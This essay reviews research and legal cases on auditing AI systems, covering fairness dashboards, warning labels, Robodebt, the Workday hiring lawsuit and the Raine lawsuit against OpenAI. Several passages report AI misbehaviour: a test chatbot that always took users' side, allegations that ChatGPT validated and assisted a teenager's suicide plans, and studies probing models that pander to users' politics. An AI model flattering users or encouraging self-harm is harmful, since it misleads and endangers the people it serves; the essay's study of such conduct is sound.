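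Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The median score on a test of how well they understood the dashboard was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards.

People who understood the dashboard better were no more likely to find the disadvantaged group, probably because the home page shows which groups score worst. Spending longer on the task helped. Users can therefore spot a problem without understanding the dashboard well, but a manager who has to choose between fairness measures needs to understand what they mean.

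Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26) and much more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness measures (0.51). The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Seven people said the page about causes had helped them most, but only two of them had used it for the task it was built for.

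These measures are easy to confuse. One of the four, the impact ratio, is a group's rate of recommendations divided by that of the most privileged group, so a higher number is better. In their discussion of misunderstandings, Verheyden and colleagues mistakenly say that a high ratio indicates unfairness.

The study recommends building short quizzes into such dashboards, which seems worth trying. It had no comparison group without the dashboard, so it does not show how much the dashboard helped people find bias.

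### Whether displays change decisions

Daish and colleagues asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates based on real criminal records. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against one racial group. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. They matched the candidates' records across race and sex, so that a fair person would have no reason to treat the groups differently.

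The average gap between a participant's refusal rates for Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points to 14, and the researchers concluded that the chart had made decisions fairer. But participants made different numbers of decisions in the three conditions, and gaps based on few decisions tend to be larger by chance. Someone who decided on four Black and four white candidates by tossing a coin would show an average gap of about 27 points. The last column gives this coin-toss gap for each condition.

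| Condition | Decisions per person | Racial gap found | Gap from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With AI advice and a bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. But coin tosses reproduce nearly the whole improvement, which suggests that the unequal numbers did distort them. The gap between male and female candidates also halved, as expected by chance. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the chart reduced anyone's bias.

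Its other results are easier to trust. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, which was not a significant change. They correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The chart also lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

Written warnings are simpler than displays of values, but both rely on informed users to protect themselves. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings in a much larger experiment. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings reduced users' moral trust in the chatbot by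 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. They did not significantly reduce users' belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. Users' belief that they were right fell by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, close to the significant drop in perceived objectivity, and the data are compatible with a drop of up to 0.2. The warning may therefore have a small effect on that belief, but an effect this small offers users little protection.

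Labels that praise a system have mixed effects too. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI labelled either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites some earlier studies in which certification labels increased trust and others in which they had no effect. One proposed explanation is that a label stops increasing trust once people trust the system enough.

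In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners energy-style labels for two image-recognition models. The labels covered accuracy and energy use, not ethics. Practitioners found them easier to understand than research papers and other reports, though some misread parts of them. Who issues the label also matters. One practitioner called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true", and the group disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. None was a complete novice, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a loan applicant would read such a label.

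The direct evidence on displays of values is limited. The two studies of fairness displays with clear sample sizes had a total of 118 participants, and none of these studies tested whether people understand an ethics label with grades from A to G.

### The argument over grades

One objection to grades is that they hide disagreement. A lake could get a B for water quality while the people who drink from it and the people who fish in it disagree about the phosphate level. A refused borrower could not tell from an A for fairness that the lender had put the reliability of its flags ahead of an equal risk of wrongful refusal.

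A grade can also become a target. A manager who has to reach a B will start with the indicators that are easiest to improve, and when the auditor averages the scores, improving almost any indicator can raise the overall grade. For example, recycling old servers may well be easier than finding out why a model keeps refusing reliable borrowers.

Defenders can reply that a display should start a discussion. The AI Ethics Impact Group presented its tables as work in progress that would need further negotiation. It hoped they could guide discussions among regulators and users, and it left those groups to decide what is acceptable. This is a good defence of the tables, because an adviser to people refused loans could point to the line on datasheets and ask the lender why half the details were missing.

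This defence is weaker for the letter grades. The same group wanted purchasing departments to filter product catalogues automatically by grade, and regulators to demand minimum grades for risky uses. Buyers won't discuss a product that a filter has already removed, and companies are bound to treat a grade as a target if they need it to sell their products. Little of what auditors find reaches the public, so a borrower may see only the letter.

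An easy improvement would be to print the worst answer under each letter grade. The company that broke data protection law would still have its C for privacy, but with "does not comply with the GDPR" written underneath.

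## Inquiries and lawsuits after harm

A warning label helps people who can still choose another product, but someone already harmed by an AI system needs to find out who made the decisions behind it and get an answer from them. Advocates of auditing expect good records to make this possible. Inquiries and lawsuits are a hard test of that expectation because, although investigators can compel people to testify and hand over documents, those decision-makers have strong reasons to resist.

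Three cases show how inquiries and lawsuits work when the responsible organisations have different structures. An Australian government department ran the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Workday, an American company, sells hiring software that other organisations use to sort applicants. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which people use for purposes the company cannot foresee. None of the cases centres on a full ethics-based audit, so they show more about what happens to records than about how good audits are. The sample is also skewed, because mistakes that someone fixes with the help of a well-kept log don't lead to inquiries.

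### Robodebt: dividing by 26

The Australian government began Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Robodebt relied heavily on income averaging, spreading the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported. According to a summary of the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, income averaging did not produce accurate results as the government used it.

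Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. (The figures are invented, and the real rules were more complicated.) A woman works for the first half of the year, loses her job and claims the benefit for the second half.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
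| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None claimed | $50 |

She earned $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would fall by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450, so the system calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850. In fact she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

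Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their work is irregular, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was used on.

The value choice was to put recovering money ahead of protecting people from false debts. An official who noticed a mismatch could have asked the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old. Andrew Wilkie (2026), a member of the Australian parliament, says the system "assumed guilt" and describes people spending years trying to prove they owed nothing.

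According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Royal Commission later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Advice that nobody wanted

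Robodebt averaged people's income by simple division, so an opaque algorithm was not to blame. People objected to this use of averaging while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging and that several oversight agencies held inquiries. The scheme nevertheless continued until 2019.

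The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses. It heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Its *Report* (2023) describes a rushed scheme whose creators showed remarkably little interest in its legality, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis.

Government lawyers were part of the problem. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the Department of Social Services' legal team sought advice to justify averaging in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether it was lawful. An auditor who checked only whether the department had consulted a lawyer would see that advice as evidence of care, so the auditor would also have to read the question the lawyer was asked.

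### What became of the referrals

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred people to several bodies for investigation. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, these included the federal police, a legal professional body and the agency that governs the public service, and all their investigations are now complete. The best publicly documented referrals are those of six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

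The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, saying in June 2024 that the Royal Commission had already examined the conduct exhaustively and that a new investigation was unlikely to find much more. After complaints, the Anti-Corruption Commission's Inspector found that the Commissioner had mishandled a declared conflict of interest and had not sufficiently removed himself from the decision. The Inspector classed this as officer misconduct, and the Anti-Corruption Commission describes the finding in its own account of the case.

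The investigation finally began in April 2025. Investigators went through thousands of documents and heard more than 40 witnesses, including all six of the people referred. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission that led to Robodebt.
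- Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, during an investigation into the scheme.

It found that the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison had been social services minister when the scheme was developed.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It concluded there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because key admissions made during its investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings. An auditor who needs candid answers faces a milder version of this problem.

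Robodebt is fairly good evidence that records can identify people, though it took nearly eleven years in Withnell's case. But the commission's task was to look for corruption in a few specific events, and both findings concern misleading somebody, not choosing a rule that produced false debts. The findings also show a weakness of process audits, because officials could have misled an auditor in 2017 in the same way they misled the Ombudsman.

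### Workday as an employer's agent

The Australian government was clearly responsible for its scheme. Responsibility is less clear when an employer buys screening software, because the employer can say that the vendor built the tool, and the vendor can say that the employer made the decision.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

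One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data, including data on employers' existing staff, and so favour applicants who resemble those staff. Workday denies this. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at traits such as race or age.

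The federal laws Mobley relies on apply to employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning ran as follows:

1. The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country have treated a third party as an agent when an employer hands over a job that employers traditionally do themselves.
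3. Deciding which applicants to reject is such a job.
4. Mobley plausibly alleges that Workday's customers handed it over to Workday's software.
5. Workday can therefore be liable as an employer.

Lin did not think it mattered that software did the work. She pointed to an earlier case in which a pension administrator was liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. If Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculations.

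Lin also tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The law creates this responsibility gap, not the opacity of the system, and treating the vendor as an agent closes it.

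Under this theory, if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove every applicant over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because a spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers.

### A hundred rejections

Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. Even if Workday knew about a discriminatory effect, that would not be enough. She let him continue with claims of *disparate impact*, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. Disparate impact is close to the auditors' definition of an embedded value, which does not require intention either.

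To support these claims at this stage, Mobley had to show it was plausible that a disparity existed and that Workday's tools had caused it. Judge Lin relied heavily on Mobley's string of rejections, along with their timing and his allegations about the training data.

Mobley's string of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. If a qualified applicant has a 5% chance of success with each application, and the results are independent, about 0.6% of such applicants will fail 100 times in a row. If the chance is 2%, about 13% will. With millions of people applying through Workday, many would have a record like Mobley's even without discrimination.

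However, the results may not be independent. If the same tool gives a person a low grade wherever they apply, one flaw in the tool could produce a hundred rejections. That is roughly what Mobley alleges, but his record alone is not enough to tell whether the tool was biased or whether a fair tool would also have graded him poorly. Finding out would require comparing large numbers of applicants from different groups.

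In May 2025 Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) is based on the idea that they share one central question, whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants. Plaintiffs have to show little at this stage, so the order allows people to be notified about the lawsuit but doesn't establish that the system discriminates.

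Workday has since lost several other attempts to narrow the case. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Lin held that the federal law on age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees. In June she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can protect people outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities by using indirect signs such as gaps in employment.

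### Who has the evidence

An audit could answer the lawsuit's central question. Workday has done bias testing, and the plaintiffs asked for the results and much else. The table shows what happened to their requests.

| Evidence | Who has it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data, code and results from bias tests | Workday | Protected by attorney-client privilege |
| Labels showing which groups people in the evaluation data belonged to | Nobody, according to Workday | The court accepted that no such data existed |
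| Customers' data on applicants | Workday's customers | Workday did not have to produce them |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies about its own workforce | Workday | Workday had to produce them |

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on the bias tests in May 2026, and Lin upheld the ruling in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was to obtain legal advice, and Workday had not sent the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege.

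So a company can tell the public that it rigorously tests its products and keep the tests secret from people who say the products harmed them. This secrecy is not evidence of bias, since the results may be good. There is also a case for the privilege, because a company that expects to hand every bad result to its opponents may prefer not to test.

But the ruling gives other companies a reason to run their audits through lawyers, and Maatman and colleagues, at the law firm Duane Morris, recommend doing so. If companies follow that advice, the findings of voluntary audits will be hardest to get during an inquiry or lawsuit, when people most need them.

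*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, warns that Workday would put the privilege at risk if it used favourable test results to defend itself in court. Privilege is also harder to claim for tests that a company runs to satisfy a regulation, such as New York City's audit law for hiring tools.

CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes a clause in Workday's contract giving each customer ownership of its content, and Beeler found that Workday could not demand customers' data whenever it liked. But some of the customers the plaintiffs approached told them to get the data from Workday. Here the customers hold the missing records, unlike in the lender's responsibility map, where the vendor held them.

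The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame for the slow progress. In January 2026 they complained that they were still waiting for documents about bias audits. Lin replied in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months.

### Where Mobley's case stands

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to stop the plaintiffs from bringing their other claims on behalf of potentially millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says that the disputed features came from two companies, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions.

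Some of these arguments are good. Two employers using different settings may have treated the same applicant differently, and someone the tool never scored has no complaint against it.

A further argument from Workday is less convincing. In the plaintiffs' declarations, it found 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and it says applicants reported the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or silence. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers keep rejecting them, so their declarations would contain mostly rejections whether or not the feature affected outcomes. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at each employer before and after it switched the feature on.

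Doing that requires applicants' ages, which are not in the data the plaintiffs obtained, so their expert did not analyse age. An analyst could perhaps estimate ages from graduation years, such as the 1995 on Mobley's CV, but the estimates would be imprecise and would require the applications.

Under Robodebt, welfare recipients who could not find old payslips lost money because the government made them disprove the debts. The plaintiffs suing Workday could lose their case because they have to prove discrimination and nobody recorded applicants' ages. In both cases, the missing records hurt the individuals, who had the least control over record-keeping.

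Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. Workday denies all liability, and no court has found that its software discriminated against anyone.

### The allegations against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI four months later. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an account by their lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, alleges that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and helped with his suicidal plans. OpenAI denied in its formal answer that ChatGPT had caused his death. No court has yet decided between these claims.

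The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) names several OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, "John Doe Employees 1-10" and ten unnamed investors as defendants. American plaintiffs use such placeholders for people they cannot yet identify, so the family, facing the problem of many hands from outside the company, sued before it knew which employees had made the decisions it objects to.

The family's complaint against OpenAI includes claims of negligence and strict product liability. To win on strict liability, the family would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the death. It would not have to show that the company was careless or identify an engineer who had done something wrong.

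### The design choices in dispute

A petition from other plaintiffs with similar cases, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists the features they consider dangerous:

- a memory that retains intimate details from earlier conversations
- mannerisms that imitate human empathy
- a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions
- a design that encourages users to keep the conversation going
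- constant availability, which can displace human relationships.

Most of these features have ordinary uses. A student may want ChatGPT to remember what they were working on, and a parent may want an answer at midnight. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI combined the features without adequate testing, safeguards or warnings, and that the combination fostered dependence in vulnerable people. In audit terms, they claim that the design favoured engagement over users' safety.

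The Raines also allege that OpenAI uses technology to block users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this is better evidence of a value choice than the general complaint about engagement, because it would show that OpenAI had the means to intervene and used them for copyright but not for self-harm.

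Even then, OpenAI might have had a good reason. Refusing to reproduce a song does no harm to the user, but abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress might harm them. Miller tested for values in artefacts by asking for the reason behind a feature, and a court could ask OpenAI for its reason. Meeting notes or test results from the time would be much more convincing than an explanation prepared for the lawsuit.

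The family also claims that OpenAI failed to warn users. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings about a flattering chatbot barely changed its influence, which gives some reason to doubt that a warning alone would have been enough. But that experiment was about everyday personal conflicts, so it is weak evidence of how a warning would affect a teenager in crisis.

Conversation logs can show what ChatGPT wrote and when, but the plaintiffs need internal documents and testimony to show what OpenAI's staff knew about the risk, which safeguards they considered and who approved the release. In their petition, they expect "terabytes" of data and many depositions. Even complete records would not settle whether the chatbot caused the harm, because a log cannot show what a person would have done without it.

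### Where the Raines' case stands

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that the Raines' lawsuit and 11 others against OpenAI be managed together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids a dozen separate arguments over the same documents, but Murphy also paused all the cases until a new judge took over and barred new motions about evidence in the meantime.

That process was still in its early stages at a hearing in July. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen lawsuits by then, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could take years.

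Eight state attorneys general also announced separate lawsuits on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta over social media. A state can press for documents without first finding a family willing to spend years in court. The accusations in these lawsuits are also unproven so far.

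### What EU law requires

In both American cases, the plaintiffs have to prove their claims with evidence that other people mostly hold. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes proof easier for some kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if nobody was at fault. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown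 that it is likely.

These rules give a company a reason to keep good records, because a missing file could count against it. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, so a European family could use them to bring a claim like the Raines'. They do not cover discrimination alone, such as the biased rejection of a job applicant, or purely financial loss, such as a false welfare debt.

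The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must write technical documentation, keep it for ten years and design the systems to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

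The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the periods in these cases. Robodebt's debts went back to 2010–11, and the age claim against Workday covers applications since September 2020. A job applicant might need a year of rejections to suspect software, and by then an employer that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted those from the first six months.

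## Interviews and compliance studies: how audits are done and whether they change anything

The AstraZeneca audit involved 14 weeks of interviews and document reading, but one case can't show whether that is typical. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) asked professional auditors about this in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. They contacted 100 people and interviewed 34, from 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audit other companies, and the other five use their own staff to check their systems.

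The interviews took place between April and August 2022, so they describe auditing before the EU adopted its AI Act and New York City began requiring audits of hiring software.

### How auditors spend their time

The auditors planned, examined and reported, in roughly the same order as financial auditors. Planning meant negotiating the scope with the client, often more than once. An audit could last from a few weeks to more than a year. Ten of the organisations mainly audited how companies govern their AI, five tested particular algorithms and four did both. The remaining four sold testing software.

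During the examination, auditors mostly listed risks and tested models, usually for unequal outcomes between groups. They put more effort into identifying risks than into measuring or reducing them. Some also built a fairer version of the client's model and let the client decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. This is useful, but an auditor who returns a year later will be checking a model they helped build.

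Auditors spent most of their time with technical staff, but also dealt with risk managers, lawyers and executives. They sought out members of the public in only a few cases. An auditor can calculate how often a model wrongly refuses applicants without meeting any of those it refused, but might not find out that nobody answers the appeals line.

Nearly every audit produced a technical report, but few of these reports left the company. Auditors mostly saw publication as something that might happen in the future.

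Schiff and colleagues also asked auditors how they knew whether an audit had succeeded. Many had no specific measure, and some were intrigued by the question because they had never really thought about it. Others judged success by whether they finished a report or whether the client followed their advice. One enjoyed telling a client that removing 20 features had produced a model with "far less disparate impact". This is one of the most concrete improvements anyone in the study describes, but the client was paying the auditor who reported it.

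Clients often made auditing difficult. One auditor complained that nobody could find the data or the people who had decided on the trade-offs. An auditor can't draw a responsibility map for such a company, even if its staff cooperate.

Auditors who volunteer for interviews have some reason to flatter their profession, so their admissions of weakness are more credible than their claims of success. They have little apparent reason to invent a lack of outside readers or of any measure of success. Schiff and colleagues concede that most external auditors did not yet meet the usual standards of independence and openness, but they think it premature to call this a failure, because somebody had to develop the methods first. That was a fair defence in 2022, but it gets weaker every year that reports stay private.

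### Principles that auditors examine and principles they leave out

In *Ethics-based AI auditing*, Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki (2024) reviewed the research that auditors can draw on. They narrowed 3,331 search results to 93 studies, all published before March 2022, and counted how many discussed each of 11 ethical principles.

| Principle | Studies, out of 93 |
|---|---|
| Justice and fairness | 83 |
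| Transparency | 54 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 41 |
| Responsibility | 39 |
| Privacy | 25 |
| Trust | 22 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 20 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 13 |
| Sustainability, dignity, solidarity | 0 |

(For the top three, the text of the review differs from its table by one study.)

The count depends on whether a study used certain words in connection with auditing, so the 83 studies on fairness may use the word in quite different senses. The pattern is still clear, and the literature offered almost nothing to help a company check whether its system respected people's dignity. Practice looked similar. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, which they can test with software.

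According to Laine and colleagues, the research is meant to serve developers and the organisations that use their systems, the wider public, researchers, auditors, users and regulators. It offers them guidance, tools, or greater awareness of what AI systems do. But the interviews suggest that the public usually had no part in the audits themselves.

### Plenty of ways to measure, few ways to follow up

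In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of auditors, including journalists, academics and campaigners. They interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 audit tools, from software packages to checklists.

In the main count, 184 of the tools help auditors set or manage standards, and 75 of those are statements of principles or something similar. Another 116 help to measure how a system performs. Only 43 help auditors discover harms in the first place, 13 support campaigns for change, and two help to communicate results. (A table in the paper gives slightly higher figures for most categories.)

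Counting tools is a crude way to find gaps. There may be only two tools for communicating results because auditors can write a report in a word processor. The interviews are better evidence of what auditors lack. Auditors wanted help finding and working with the people a system affects, and they struggled to get trustworthy data. One said that companies mostly let in people who are "willing to say nice things" about the technology.

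Auditors without company access may face retaliation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company at first suggested that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped that claim after the Commission called it inaccurate. Several auditors also worried about the American computer-misuse law, as Sandvig and colleagues had in 2014. A journalist said that getting a single tool running took an "insane" amount of legal work.

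The same journalist distrusted official access because a company that grants it also controls what the auditor sees. The suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders who rely on outputs miss a lot of information, as the comparison of access levels below shows.

### Which auditors get results

The same five researchers also studied which audits had consequences. In *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), they collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined prominent auditors outside universities. They concluded that only some audits lead to the intended accountability, and that journalists had the most effect.

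Some of the consequences were substantial. An algorithm for allocating liver transplants, which journalists had found to favour rich, urban patients, went out of use. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against algorithmic cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities. In Britain, Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, helped overturn the government's exam-grading algorithm. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

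Academic audits usually had no visible effect when they appeared, and the effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear. One exception was an audit that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue set the audit's scope. It later stopped using facial analysis, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. It is hard to know whether the audit gave managers an argument they needed or the complaint would have been enough without it.

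The comparison favours journalists because Birhane and colleagues chose well-known newsrooms, which publicise their successes, while consultants work under confidentiality agreements. A consultant who persuaded a client to abandon a harmful product might never be able to mention it. The study therefore shows that public audits can force changes, but it can't rule out that private audits do too.

Birhane and colleagues think that the type of auditor matters less than whether an audit names a target, makes specific demands and reaches somebody with power, so it doesn't follow that companies should dismiss their auditors and rely on reporters. The one with power was a court in the Idaho case and is usually the client in a voluntary audit.

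### What an auditor can learn from outputs, internals and documents

An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the company lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes access to a system's outputs, to its internals, and to records of its development and use.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
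|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | That a failure exists, and how often it occurs in the auditor's tests | Whether there are failures the tests missed, and what causes the known ones |
| Internals (white-box) | Which inputs break the model, what information it represents, and what abilities further training brings out | Who made the design choices, and why |
| Documents and data (outside-the-box) | Where the data came from, what the developers decided and what their own tests found | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

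Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers when people mention that they are conservative or liberal. With outputs alone, the auditor can look for differences across many conversations, but if none appear, the next conversation might still reveal one. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the program can't, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, so it could not easily tailor its answers to them.

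A successful guess would be weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model can represent the user's politics without using that information in its answer, just as it can represent loyalty without favouring it. A failed guess isn't conclusive either, since a better program might have succeeded.

For the lender from earlier sections, outputs and repayment records would reveal many of the differences in error rates. The model's internals might reveal that it inferred applicants' groups from their postcodes. But only the documents could show that the credit committee chose the cut-off and what alternatives it considered.

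Companies object that wider access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose remote interfaces that let auditors run tests without copying a model, secure rooms on the company's premises, and confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors sign. On-site access has a precedent, since nuclear inspectors from about 80 countries already work this way. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

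### Who pays the auditor

HireVue controlled the scope of its own audit, which is a clear conflict of interest. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow question, and can then answer it honestly.

Finance offers a partial remedy. Casper and colleagues describe how American law requires the auditors of public companies to follow independence rules, register with an oversight board and meet its common standards. Companies still pay their auditors, but they can't set the rules for the audit.

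Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a more modest step, which is to make auditors disclose the conditions under which they worked. An audit card would have six entries:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work.

In the card, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. To see how much of this was already standard practice, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and 2025. A report got 2 points for covering an item fully, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

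The reports averaged 1.25 for what they evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it. They averaged 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three reports scored above zero on selection and payment, all from companies that had developed the models. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, scored zero on that entry. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so these evaluators may have had excellent safeguards, but readers couldn't tell from the reports.

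The reports mostly concern capabilities and safety, so they are a rough guide to ethics audits. The study also included interviews with ten experts, whose answers suggest that some of the problems from 2022 had persisted. Outside evaluators still depended on companies for voluntary access, and people judged an evaluator's quality informally, by reputation. Policymakers tended not to read the reports in detail.

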